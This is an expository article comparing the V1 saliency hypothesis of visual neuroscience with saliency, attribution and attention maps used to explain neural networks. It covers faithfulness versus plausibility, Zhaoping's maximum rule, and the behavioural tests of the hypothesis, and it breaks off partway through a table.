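# The V1 saliency hypothesis and the faithfulness of attention and attribution maps in AI

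## Two kinds of saliency map and what a faithful explanation is

A saliency map assigns a number to every place in an image, and researchers usually display it as a heat map with high numbers in red. In neuroscience, the number represents how strongly a place attracts a viewer's attention. In artificial intelligence, it represents how much a place mattered to a neural network's output, and engineers compute such maps to explain that output. The V1 saliency hypothesis is a neuroscience hypothesis about the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. It holds that V1 computes a map of how strongly each place in view attracts attention, regardless of what the viewer is looking for.

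Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, showed photographs to 25 people, who pressed keys to sort them into categories while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers also gave the photographs to a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, and used a method called Grad-CAM to mark the areas that contributed to its answer. This produced two maps of each photograph. For a photograph of a lighthouse, both maps might well highlight the tower and leave the sky unmarked, but the unmarked sky means something different in each. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so if nobody looked at the sky, nobody examined it closely. The network, as Müller and colleagues point out, processed the sky just as much as the tower, so an unmarked sky in its map means only that the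 sky did not contribute to the classification.

Researchers still print the two kinds of map side by side. *HumanVQA* (2026) pairs maps for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with maps of human gaze for the same picture and question. In the model's map, red marks regions where masking hurt the model's performance, while in the human map it marks regions where people looked.

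### Receptive fields, gaze and attention

Signals from the retina pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to V1, at the back of the brain. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons cover neighbouring patches, so the layout of V1 follows the layout of the scene. Neurons also respond to different features within their patch, such as an edge at a particular angle, a colour or a direction of motion. This is called feature tuning, and a neuron is said to "prefer" the feature that makes it fire fastest. Stimuli outside the receptive field can still raise or lower the response. The V1 hypothesis relies heavily on this influence, because V1 neurons that prefer similar features inhibit one another when their patches are close together, and neurons responding to an item unlike its neighbours receive little of this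 inhibition.

Because only the centre of the retina resolves fine detail, the eyes have to keep moving, mostly in quick jumps called saccades. A midbrain structure, the superior colliculus, specifies where a saccade will land. Zhaoping (2026), in *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*, divides vision into looking and seeing. Looking selects a small fraction of the visual input, typically by shifting gaze to it, and seeing recognises what has been selected. The brain lacks the energy, wiring and time to recognise everything at once. In this account, a location's saliency is how strongly it attracts attention because of the visual input alone. Zhaoping proposes that the highest V1 response to a location represents its saliency, and that the superior colliculus reads the resulting map.

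A red jacket in a crowd dressed in grey will catch the eye of someone with no interest in jackets. Psychologists call this bottom-up attention because the stimulus drives it. Searching the same crowd for a friend in a grey coat takes top-down attention, which depends on goals and knowledge. In ordinary viewing the two mix. Zhaoping notes that the effects of saliency are typically short-lived, and that the meaning of objects often predicts later gaze shifts better than saliency does.

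A record of where people looked over several seconds is therefore a record of behaviour, which has several causes besides saliency, and not a saliency map in the neuroscientist's sense. The people looking at lighthouses had a task, and viewers also tend to look at the middle of a picture even when the relevant content lies elsewhere. Attention can also shift without the eyes moving. Calling a gaze map a map of "human attention" can obscure these differences. Even the human side of the comparison involves two different things, the gaze that an eye tracker measures and the internal map that a theory proposes.

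### Scores, layers and tokens

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new values from those of the layer before. Early layers tend to detect colours and textures, and later ones shapes and whole objects. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class the classifier can predict, such as lighthouse or windmill. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

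A map of the pixels that raised a class's probability can differ from a map of the pixels that raised its score. The probability of "lighthouse" rises if the lighthouse score goes up, but also if the windmill score goes down. The probability map may therefore highlight pixels that only lowered the windmill score.

The usual name for the network kind of map, where authors want to avoid confusion with vision science, is attribution map. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, give a definition broad enough to cover most methods:

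$$S = \Phi(f, x, c)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the image and $c$ the class in question. The method $\Phi$ gives each location a signed score for its contribution to the evidence for $c$, so a location can count for or against the class. Changing $c$ from "lighthouse" to "windmill" changes the map even though the image is the same. The proposed V1 map depends only on the scene and the direction of gaze, not on what the viewer wants to know, so it has no counterpart to $c$.

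That extra variable causes trouble because people who look at an attribution map often do not know which question it answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what such maps are for. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions about the same photograph. Fur texture may help to tell the two breeds apart but be irrelevant to why the network answered "dog" and not "cat".

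Language models, and many recent vision models, work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in an image, it is usually a small square patch. Most of these models are transformers, in which each layer lets a token take in information from other tokens. The attention weight is the share of another token's information that a token takes in, and an attention map displays these weights over the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces a well-known example from an earlier model with an attention component. The model reads that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, and has to answer where Sandra is. The largest weight falls on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Researchers have argued for years about whether such a weight justifies the natural conclusion that the model gave its answer because of that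 word.

### How one name came to cover both

The term "saliency map" in neuroscience goes back to a 1984 memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Selecting One Among the Many* (Koch and Ullman, 1984), later published as *Shifts in selective visual attention* (Koch and Ullman, 1985). Koch and Ullman started from the view that the visual system registers simple features everywhere at once but analyses complex forms at only one place at a time. It therefore has to select the next place before it has recognised what is there. They proposed separate maps for features such as colour, orientation and direction of movement. Each map records how much a place differs from its surroundings, so a red blob is more conspicuous among green blobs than among red ones. The saliency map combines these maps into "one global measure of conspicuity". A winner-take-all network then finds the most active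 location in the saliency map and passes that location's properties on for closer analysis. Itti and Koch (2001) later called this the first explicit, neurally plausible computational architecture for controlling visual attention.

In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned the idea into a program that runs on photographs. It computes 42 feature maps (six for intensity, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation), boosts those with a few strong peaks, and combines them into a single map. In one photograph, the model selected an orange telephone box, the most salient object, after 92 milliseconds of simulated time. It then suppressed that location and moved on to the next most salient one. Itti and colleagues cited evidence for a saliency map in the posterior parietal cortex and in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. The V1 hypothesis,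 which dates from the late 1990s, gives the map the same role but places it in V1, a much earlier stage of vision.

The neural network sense of "saliency" has a separate origin. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to shrink networks by deleting parameters, and they defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it. They argued against the habit of deleting the smallest parameters first, because a parameter's size is a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) cited that paper for the word and applied the idea to inputs, defining a pixel's saliency as the change in the network's training error when the pixel is removed.

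One of their networks used 64 brain scans of eight people to predict how often they were making saccades, and its saliency map highlighted the visual cortex. "Salient" here meant useful for the prediction, not likely to attract someone's gaze.

The modern usage spread from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Its "class saliency map" ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class, measured by how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. This quantity is different from the one used in vision science. It is hard to establish whether the name came from there, because the paper's thirteen references include neither Koch and Ullman nor Itti. They also don't include Mørch or the paper on deleting parameters.

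Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in an international competition. Their method had an error rate of 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels and never given an object's position. The winner, which had learned from more than image labels, had an error rate of 29.9%. But the result gave people two separate reasons to like a map. It may track what the network is sensitive to, or it may highlight the pixels a person expects.

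### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. They argue that much of the literature conflates the two.

To show that an explanation can help people without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model with heat maps over words. When the model's output is correct, the system highlights random content words. When the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the model more when the map looks sensible, and their own decisions improve. But the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. The system would still score well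 in an experiment that measured only whether the maps helped people.

The opposite case, a faithful map that looks unreasonable, is less exotic. Müller and colleagues describe earlier work on classifiers of skin disease whose maps highlighted fingers or lips instead of the diseased skin. They also mention that snow may help a network label a dog a husky. If a skin classifier did rely on lips, a map that highlights them would be faithful, even though a dermatologist would find it absurd. A hospital ought to see this map before it buys the system, but a panel that rates maps by how reasonable they look would give it a low score.

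So human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need one. They also reject correct answers supplied by humans as a standard, since an explanation has to work for a model's mistakes too. Stefani and colleagues nonetheless compare the attribution maps of three families of networks with eye-tracking data, which they treat as ground truth. They describe the result as the fidelity of the maps to human gaze. This is a reasonable measure of how much a network resembles people, but it cannot show that a map is right about the network. If a classifier depends on snow while people look at the dog, an accurate map should match their gaze poorly. *HumanVQA* is more cautious and presents its gaze comparison as preliminary, qualitative corroboration.

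A heat map ranks parts of the input by how much they mattered to the output, and one can test this ranking by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the output, while erasing the lowest-ranked parts should leave it the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently. But the effect of one part often depends on another. In a film review, the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and no single number for "bad" can express that.

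They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it leaves something out and will always fail on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. The V1 hypothesis should be judged the same way, since it is much simpler than the visual cortex.

### Three questions about V1

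Whether the V1 case is a usable model for explaining AI depends on three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

If the V1 hypothesis is right, V1's saliency map is a working part of the brain, which the superior colliculus uses to move the eyes. An attribution map is computed for an observer, and the network's answer would have been the same without it. Attention weights are closer to V1's map in this respect, since the model does use them. The V1 hypothesis is also, in a sense, an explanation itself. It explains why the eyes jumped to a certain place, and one can ask how faithful that explanation is. But an attribution map is supposed to explain a classification rather than a shift of gaze, and in human vision classification is part of seeing rather than looking.

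Whether engineers should copy the mechanism is a separate question. They could build into a network the kind of competition thought to occur among V1 neurons, so that whatever stands out from its surroundings gets the strongest response. One reason for doubt is that a classifier may rely on a uniform field of snow, which hardly stands out.

The experiments on the V1 saliency hypothesis, if they are good ones, could also set a standard for testing attribution and attention maps, even if V1's map turns out to be a different kind of object and a poor design to imitate. The hypothesis specifies a brain area, a quantity in it and a behaviour that the quantity should control, so experiments can contradict it. Researchers have tested it by recording from V1, damaging it and timing people's searches. Such tests should be easier in artificial neural networks, at least in principle, because researchers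 can read every internal value, remove any part and run the same input again.

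## How V1 is proposed to compute saliency

The hypothesis proposes that the firing rates of V1 neurons control gaze. V1 neurons respond to particular features, but saliency is not tied to any one feature, since a place can be salient because of its colour, tilt or movement. In *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map*, Zhaoping and Zhe (2015) partly attribute the traditional belief that the saliency map is in the parietal or frontal cortex to this apparent mismatch.

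Li Zhaoping, who proposed the V1 hypothesis and published her early papers as Zhaoping Li, argued that the mismatch is harmless. Moving the eyes to the most salient place requires only finding the neuron that fires fastest and the location of its receptive field, whatever feature that neuron prefers. Most of the saliency computation therefore happens earlier, in the interactions that make some V1 neurons fire faster than others.

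### From the image to V1 responses

Many of the experiments use a screen full of short bars that are identical except for one, called the singleton. Each bar falls within the receptive fields of many V1 neurons. A red vertical bar excites neurons that prefer vertical edges, neurons that prefer red, and neurons that prefer the combination. It also excites neurons with slightly different preferences, because tuning is not exact. *Psychophysical Tests of the Hypothesis of a Bottom-Up Saliency Map* (Zhaoping and May, 2007) gives the example of a neuron that prefers an edge two degrees from vertical but has a tuning width of 15 degrees.

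A tilted bar among vertical ones stands out in V1 because of its surroundings. Without their influence, neurons that prefer the tilt would respond to it about as strongly as neurons that prefer vertical edges respond to the other bars.

### Iso-feature suppression

Zhaoping calls the mutual inhibition of similarly tuned V1 neurons "iso-feature suppression". In the display of bars, neurons responding to neighbouring vertical bars inhibit one another. A neuron responding to the tilted bar receives much less inhibition, because the neighbouring neurons that share its preference have no tilted bars to respond to. It therefore fires faster than the others. The same happens with colour, direction of motion and even eye of origin (which eye received the stimulus).

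The inhibition travels through connections within V1, between neurons whose receptive fields are close together but need not overlap. Physiologists have found the effect in anaesthetised animals, which suggests that it does not depend on what the animal is looking for. Its strength varies with how much a bar's orientation differs from that of its surroundings. Zhaoping and May cite recordings in which a bar at right angles to its surroundings evoked 45 spikes per second and a bar only 20 degrees off evoked 25, while the background response was 20.

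Li, in *A V1 Model of Pop Out and Asymmetry in Visual Search*, simulated these interactions. For every location $i$ and preferred orientation $\theta$, the model has an excitatory neuron, which receives the visual input and sends the output, and an inhibitory partner. Their membrane potentials, $x$ and $y$, change over time as follows:

$$\dot{x}_{i\theta} = -\alpha_x x_{i\theta} - \sum_{\Delta\theta}\psi(\Delta\theta)\,g_y(y_{i,\theta+\Delta\theta}) + J_0\,g_x(x_{i\theta}) + \sum_{j\neq i,\theta'} J_{i\theta,j\theta'}\,g_x(x_{j\theta'}) + I_{i\theta} + I_0$$

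$$\dot{y}_{i\theta} = -\alpha_y y_{i\theta} + g_x(x_{i\theta}) + \sum_{j\neq i,\theta'} W_{i\theta,j\theta'}\,g_x(x_{j\theta'}) + I_c$$

The functions $g_x$ and $g_y$ convert potentials into firing rates, and $I_{i\theta}$ is the input from the image. The $\alpha$ terms pull each potential back to rest, $J_0$ is self-excitation, $\psi$ spreads inhibition among orientations at one location, and $I_0$ and $I_c$ are background inputs.

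The connections $W$ produce suppression between locations in two steps. An excitatory neuron at location $j$ excites the inhibitory neuron at location $i$, which then inhibits its excitatory partner. Since $W$ links neurons with similar preferred orientations, the response to a bar is suppressed most by neighbouring bars with a similar orientation, an effect called iso-feature suppression. The connections $J$ instead strengthen responses to bars that line up into a smooth contour. Real V1 also has a general suppression between nearby neurons regardless of their preferences. Zhaoping and May treat these last two effects as weaker than iso-feature suppression and leave them out where they would not change a prediction.

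All the bars in one of Li's simulated images had the same input strength, so any difference in the output came from the interactions. When the target was a cross among vertical bars, its horizontal bar evoked 2.4 times the average response. A vertical bar among crosses did not stand out, because every cross contains a vertical bar too. People show the same asymmetry. But the model covered only orientation and treated all orientations alike, so it could not explain why a slightly tilted line is easier to find among vertical lines than a vertical line is among tilted ones.

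### The highest response at each location

Many neurons respond to each location, and the hypothesis needs a rule for getting one saliency value out of them. Write $O_i$ for the response of neuron $i$. Then the quantity that matters at location $x$ is

$$R(x) = \max_{i\,:\,x\,\in\,\mathrm{RF}_i} O_i$$

where $\mathrm{RF}_i$ is the receptive field of neuron $i$, so the maximum runs over all neurons whose receptive fields cover $x$. The saliency of $x$ depends on how $R(x)$ compares with the values of $R$ elsewhere in the same image. The location with the largest $R$ is the likeliest to attract gaze. Weaker responses to the same location contribute nothing.

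The comparison with other locations is essential. A response of 20 spikes per second makes a location salient if the others evoke about 8, but hardly if they evoke 19. For displays with one singleton and many similar background items, Zhaoping and Zhe suggest the measure

$$z = \frac{r_1 - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_1$ is the highest response to the singleton, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the highest responses to the background items. A singleton with a larger $z$ tends to be more salient. Saliency may also depend on the ratio of $r_1$ to $\bar{r}$ and on the singleton's distance from the centre of gaze, which Zhaoping and Zhe keep the same for all their singletons.

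Li's simulation shows why the standard deviation belongs in the formula. A circle with a gap in it, among closed circles, evoked a response only 1.1 times the average. But the closed circles evoked such uniform responses that the target still lay 9.7 standard deviations above the mean. With the roles reversed, a closed circle among open ones came out at 1.02 times the average and only 0.4 standard deviations above it. (Li took the mean and standard deviation over the whole image, target included.)

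To see what taking the maximum does, suppose that V1 had only two neurons for each bar, one tuned to orientation and one to colour. The firing rates below are illustrative, in spikes per second.

| Bar | Orientation neuron | Colour neuron | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background bar | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Unique tilt | 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Unique colour | 8 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Unique in both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

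Under the maximum rule, all three singletons are equally salient because each one's response exceeds the background response by 12. If the background responses had a standard deviation of 2, each singleton would have a $z$ of 6. In a more varied display with a standard deviation of 6, each would have a $z$ of only 2. If the responses were added instead, the tilted bar and the coloured bar would still exceed the background by 12 each, but the bar unique in both tilt and colour would exceed it by 24.

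Real V1 complicates this example in two ways. First, responses vary from one presentation to the next, and the higher of two varying responses is on average higher than either. As Zhaoping and Zhe point out, people should therefore find the doubly unique bar slightly faster on average, even though the two responses are not added. Second, V1 also contains neurons tuned to both colour and orientation. When a bar is unique only in its tilt, such a neuron still receives inhibition from neighbours responding to the same colour. When the bar is unique in both, the neuron escapes both kinds of inhibition and might fire at, say, 24. This one kind of neuron would then determine the location's saliency, still without any summing.

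An advantage for items that are unique in two features does not refute the maximum rule. Zhaoping and May derive a sharper prediction from items that are unique in two orientations, such as a pair of crossed bars. V1 has no neurons tuned to both orientations, so the pair should be no more salient than the more salient bar alone. If saliency were a sum of responses, the pair would be more salient. Reaction times have since favoured the maximum rule.

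### Adding feature maps into a master map

The older scheme, which Koch and Ullman outlined and Itti and colleagues turned into a program, adds. Its 42 feature maps first merge into three "conspicuity maps", for intensity ($\bar{I}$), colour ($\bar{C}$) and orientation ($\bar{O}$). The input to the master saliency map is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{N}(\bar{I}) + \mathcal{N}(\bar{C}) + \mathcal{N}(\bar{O})\right)$$

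The operator $\mathcal{N}$ rescales a map so that its highest peak has a fixed value $M$, finds the average $\bar{m}$ of all the other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M - \bar{m})^2$. This preserves a map with one outstanding peak and sets a map to zero if all its peaks are equal.

The illustrative firing rates can serve as peak values in the colour and orientation maps. With $M$ set to 1, a singleton's response of 20 becomes 1 and the background's 8 becomes 0.4, so the multiplier is $(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36$. For a bar with a unique tilt, the orientation map contributes 0.36 and the uniform colour map contributes nothing. Dividing the total by three gives a saliency of 0.12. A uniquely coloured bar also gets 0.12, while a bar unique in both gets twice as much, 0.24.

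Despite this difference, similar features compete in both schemes, because Itti and colleagues designed $\mathcal{N}$ as a coarse copy of the inhibition between neighbouring similar features in the cortex. They also assumed that different kinds of feature contribute independently to saliency, so they add the contributions. The sum needs a separate map, whose values do not depend on which feature produced them. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, place the control of attention mostly in the dorsal stream, the chain of visual areas concerned with location, which includes the posterior parietal cortex. Neuroscientists therefore looked for the saliency map in higher areas, where neurons are less selective for features.

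The V1 hypothesis needs no extra map, but it makes a stronger claim about firing rates. Itti and colleagues rescale their maps because colour contrast and orientation contrast have different ranges and are not directly comparable. Under the V1 hypothesis, 20 spikes per second from a colour neuron signal the same saliency as 20 from an orientation neuron within the same image, without any rescaling. Because the theory has no weights to adjust for each feature, it has less room to accommodate results that conflict with its predictions.

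Zhaoping and May also argue that adding up the responses to a location would be difficult for the brain. Receptive fields over the same spot differ in size and shape, and many overlap only partly, so it is unclear which responses to add and with what weights. The responses may also come from different objects. In their example, a green leaf floats on a golden pond above a dark fish. A neuron tuned to green responds to the leaf, but a neuron tuned to vertical edges might be responding to the leaf, the fish or a ripple. To decide whether the two responses belong together, the brain would have to work out which object caused each one. This is close to recognising the objects, and saliency is supposed to guide the eyes before recognition.

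This argument is reasonable for neurons but weaker against the program, whose maps share one grid and add up point by point. It also doesn't show that the brain takes a strict maximum. Zhaoping and May concede that their data can't conclusively rule out a rule between the maximum and the sum, especially one close to the maximum.

### Why the map is feature-blind although its neurons are not

Recognising a bar from V1 activity requires the neurons' firing rates and preferred features, but finding the most salient location requires only the firing rates and the positions of the receptive fields. Zhaoping and May compare the responses to bids in "a universal currency", where the highest bid wins regardless of which feature the neuron prefers.

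"Feature-blind" therefore describes how another structure uses the responses. The neurons keep their tuning, and later visual areas can use the same responses to work out what the bar looks like. The proposed map is V1's ordinary output with the preferred features ignored, rather than the output of a separate sheet of saliency neurons.

Under the V1 saliency hypothesis, a location can be salient because of a feature that the viewer cannot perceive. V1 has many neurons that respond mainly to one eye, but people normally cannot tell which eye received a stimulus. An item shown to the left eye among items shown to the right should still attract gaze, because the neurons responding to it receive little of the inhibition that neurons preferring the same eye exert on each other. Experiments have confirmed that such items attract gaze.

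### How the superior colliculus reads the map

In 2007, Zhaoping and May wrote that the hypothesis did not specify what reads the map, but suggested the superior colliculus as a likely candidate. In her 2026 review, Zhaoping makes the colliculus part of the theory. V1 neurons connect to it directly. The fastest fibres leaving the visual cortex run to the colliculus, and most of them come from V1. Saliency signals arise in V1 about 40 to 60 milliseconds after an image appears.

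Zhaoping even calls V1 a motor cortex for eye movements triggered by a stimulus. V1 reaches the eye muscles indirectly, through the colliculus in the brain stem, just as the ordinary motor cortex reaches muscles through the brain stem and spinal cord. The colliculus also receives signals from the retina and other visual areas, so the eyes may not move to the location that V1 signals as most salient.

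It is less clear how the colliculus could reliably find the highest response. Hendler, Segev and Shamir (2025), in *Noise correlations and neuronal diversity may limit the utility of winner-take-all readout*, simulated a readout that picks the single most active neuron. People are more than 96% accurate at finding targets that stand out. The readout matched this accuracy with roughly 10,000 neurons per item when all the simulated neurons had the same properties. But real neurons differ, so an excitable neuron responding to a background item can fire more than a less excitable one responding to the target. With realistic differences, even large populations did not match human accuracy. Picking the most active group of similar neurons solved that problem, but the random fluctuations that neighbouring neurons share then limited accuracy.

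Hendler and colleagues measured neurons in the archerfish counterpart of the colliculus, so their figures may not apply to monkeys or people. Still, the figures make it hard to believe a literal reading of the rule, in which one neuron decides for the whole brain. Zhaoping and Zhe avoid the most literal version by using "a neuron" to mean the most responsive member of a local population with similar tuning. The colliculus would still have to produce a reliable result from noisy responses.

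Through this readout, the brain uses V1's map to choose where to look next. This choice requires only the rank order of the responses, so the colliculus doesn't need to calculate their mean or standard deviation. Researchers calculate these for the measure $z$, which is only their description of the responses, to compare one display with another.

If the hypothesis is right, changing V1 responses should change where the eyes go. Researchers have activated small parts of V1 in monkeys with electric current and with light, and the monkeys' eyes moved towards the corresponding location. This is good evidence that V1 activity can direct gaze, but weaker evidence that V1 computes saliency, because electrical stimulation of the frontal eye field, the parietal cortex and other visual areas can also evoke saccades.

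## Tests of the V1 hypothesis and the evidence against it

Stimulating V1 moves the eyes, but so does stimulating several other areas. A better test would use a property that V1 has and those areas lack, and predict how it should affect where people look or how fast they find things. Researchers have run several such tests, and most of the results favour the hypothesis. Zhaoping, who proposed it, is an author of all the supporting behavioural studies below, two of the three supporting brain-imaging studies, and the monkey recordings that linked strong early V1 responses to fast saccades. She was also one of the observers in several of the experiments.

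### Gaze follows a difference that people cannot see

The V1 hypothesis predicts that a bar shown only to the left eye will attract gaze when all the other bars are shown only to the right eye, even though it looks just like them. When Wolfe and Franzel asked people in 1988 to find a white dot that differed from the other dots only in which eye it was shown to, they did no better than chance. V1 is the only cortical area in which many neurons respond mainly to one eye, so if such an item attracts gaze, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

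People cannot recognise which eye a bar is shown to, so in 2008 Zhaoping measured this attraction indirectly. She asked people to find a bar with a unique tilt, and made eye of origin irrelevant to the task. They found the tilted bar faster when it was also the only bar shown to its eye. They took longer when a different bar, far from the target, was the only one shown to its eye. In 2012 she repeated the experiment with an eye tracker, and in most trials of the second kind people looked at the irrelevant bar before the target. She found a similar effect with letters. Finding a T among Ls normally takes longer the more Ls there are, but not if the T is shown to one eye and the Ls to the other.

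Zhaoping (2018), in *Ocularity Feature Contrast Attracts Attention Exogenously*, extended the idea to items that both eyes receive in unequal strength. If $C_L$ and $C_R$ are the contrasts of an item in the left and right eye, its ocularity is

$$O = \frac{C_L - C_R}{C_L + C_R}$$

so an item that only the left eye receives has an ocularity of 1, and a balanced item has 0. Four observers, including Zhaoping, searched an array of 660 bars. They were faster when the target had a unique eye of origin, and also when every bar reached both eyes but the target was nine times brighter in one eye and the other bars were nine times brighter in the other. In a further experiment with six observers and an eye tracker, the effect was clear only at the largest of three ocularity differences.

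Some results did not replicate. An irrelevant odd bar did not significantly slow the four observers compared with a display without one. Zhaoping suggests that a detour of about 200 milliseconds is hard to detect in searches that took one to two seconds, about twice as long as in 2008. A bar in one eye among bars in both eyes also did not speed up the search, although a bar in both eyes among bars in one eye did. Zhaoping's explanation, proposed after this failure, was that the one-eyed bar looked shiny, which had made her instinctively look away from it. She tested this by limiting the difference between the eyes to 0.15 seconds, too brief for much of a shine to develop, and the expected effect appeared. But some observers now saw a flicker, which might have attracted attention by itself, so she tested nine observers with a difference that faded out smoothly. None noticed a change, and they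 still found the target faster when the initial difference was large.

These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which the saliency map first arises in parietal or frontal cortex, where information about eye of origin is scarce. They are weaker evidence against a map that arises in the superior colliculus, which receives some input directly from the retinas, before the signals from the two eyes merge.

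### Irrelevant bars and mixed pairs of disks

Zhaoping and May tested whether a location's saliency depends on the highest response to it or on the sum of the responses. They placed a texture of left-tilted bars next to one of right-tilted bars. The border stands out because bars there have fewer neighbours of their own orientation and so receive less suppression. In their illustration, a border bar evokes 10 spikes per second and a bar elsewhere evokes 5. They then overlaid the whole texture with alternating horizontal and vertical bars. Each of these bars also evokes 10 spikes per second, because it has few neighbours of its own orientation.

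Under the maximum rule, the border should disappear because the highest response is now 10 everywhere. If the responses are summed, the border gets 20 and the rest gets 15, so the difference of 5 remains. Three people reported which side of the screen the border was on. They took about half a second with the plain texture and at least 95% longer with the extra bars.

Zhaoping and May tested whether people were averaging the two bars at each place and seeing a muddle of orientations. They replaced each pair of bars with one bar at the average orientation. Each person still took at least 59% longer with the original overlay than with this control. Making the irrelevant bars more alike, which should increase the suppression among them, made the search easier, as the hypothesis predicts.

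A defender of summing can reply that the ratio of responses matters, not the difference. The ratio at the border falls from 10/5 = 2 to 20/15 = 1.33, so search should slow somewhat. Zhaoping and May answer that people hardly slow down when the tilt contrast at a border falls from 90 to 20 degrees, although V1 recordings suggest that this lowers the ratio from about 2.25 to 1.25. A fall to 1.33 should therefore not double the search time. This is a good argument, but it compares ratios from V1 recordings with the reaction times of different subjects looking at different displays.

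In another experiment, four people found a border faster when it differed in both colour and orientation than when it differed in only one of them. Four people (one of them Zhaoping) were no faster when the border differed in two orientations than when it differed in one. Both results agree with the maximum rule, given the combinations of features that V1 neurons prefer.

Zhaoping (2022), in *Parallel Advantage*, tested a prediction that is the opposite of the usual rule in visual search. The receptive field of an orientation-tuned V1 neuron can have a strip where light excites the neuron beside a strip where darkness does. A pair of disks, one white and one black, therefore best excites a neuron whose preferred orientation is at right angles to the line through the disks, because the white disk can fall on one strip and the black disk on the other. Two disks of the same colour best excite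 a neuron aligned with them. The target is a same-coloured pair among many mixed pairs that all point the same way. To a person, it looks most different when it is at right angles to the others. In V1, however, the neurons that respond to such a target prefer the same orientation as those that respond to the background, so suppression is strong. The target should therefore be easier to find when it is parallel to the other pairs.

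Ten observers, including Zhaoping, did 400 trials each, and on average they found the parallel target faster. The advantage came mostly from targets more than 14 degrees from the centre of the screen. For nearer targets it became significant only in the second half of the trials. This result would have been hard to predict without knowing what V1 neurons respond to. It shows that orientation signals of the kind found in V1 affect where people look, though a later structure could compute saliency from those signals.

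### A reaction-time prediction with nothing to adjust

These predictions are only about which of two searches should be faster. Even if the data agree, another brain area could have contributed to the difference. Zhaoping and Zhe therefore looked for a prediction of the reaction times themselves.

They considered displays with one singleton among many identical bars and assumed that the background responses are the same whichever singleton is present. The time to find the singleton then depends only on the highest response to it, $r$:

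$$\mathrm{RT} = f(r)$$

The function $f$ decreases, because a stronger response means a faster search, but its exact shape turns out not to matter.

Write C for a bar with a unique colour, O for a unique orientation and CO for a bar unique in both. If V1 had only neurons tuned to colour and neurons tuned to orientation, with responses $r^C$ and $r^O$ to these singletons, then

$$\mathrm{RT}_{CO} = f(\max(r^C, r^O)) = \min(f(r^C), f(r^O)) = \min(\mathrm{RT}_C, \mathrm{RT}_O)$$

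The highest response gives the shortest reaction time, so the maximum over responses becomes a minimum over reaction times. Psychologists call this a race model because the faster of two processes determines the result.

Response times vary from trial to trial, so the equation describes distributions. If we repeatedly draw one colour time and one orientation time at random and keep the shorter, the resulting distribution should match the distribution of times for the doubly unique bar. For example, if each single-feature search takes 500 or 700 milliseconds with equal probability, its average is 600. The shorter of two draws is 500 three times out of four, so the average for the doubly unique bar should be 550.

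People are faster than this race model predicts. The equation failed for about half of the eight observers, more than expected by chance. V1 neurons tuned to both colour and orientation can explain the extra speed, but nobody knows how strongly they respond, so the hypothesis cannot predict how much faster people should be.

Zhaoping and Zhe avoided this problem by adding motion direction (M) and finding an equation in which the unknown responses appear on both sides. They assumed that V1 has neurons tuned to any one or two of the three features but none tuned to all three. In the table below, the superscript lists the features a neuron is tuned to, and the subscript lists which of those features are unique to the bar. For example, $r^{CO}_{C}$ is the response of a colour-and-orientation neuron to a bar that is unique in colour but not in tilt. The table omits neurons that respond to the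 singleton as they would to a background bar, because these neurons never give the highest response.

| Singleton | Responses that can determine its saliency |
|---|---|
| C | $r^{C}_{C},\ r^{CM}_{C},\ r^{CO}_{C}$ |
| M | $r^{M}_{M},\ r^{CM}_{M},\ r^{MO}_{M}$ |
| O | $r^{O}_{O},\ r^{CO}_{O},\ r^{MO}_{O}$ |
| CMO | $r^{C}_{C},\ r^{M}_{M},\ r^{O}_{O},\ r^{CM}_{CM},\ r^{CO}_{CO},\ r^{MO}_{MO}$ |
| CM | $r^{C}_{C},\ r^{M}_{M},\ r^{CM}_{CM},\ r^{CO}_{C},\ r^{MO}_{M}$ |
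| CO | $r^{C}_{C},\ r^{O}_{O},\ r^{CM}_{C},\ r^{CO}_{CO},\ r^{MO}_{O}$ |
| MO | $r^{M}_{M},\ r^{O}_{O},\ r^{CM}_{M},\ r^{CO}_{O},\ r^{MO}_{MO}$ |

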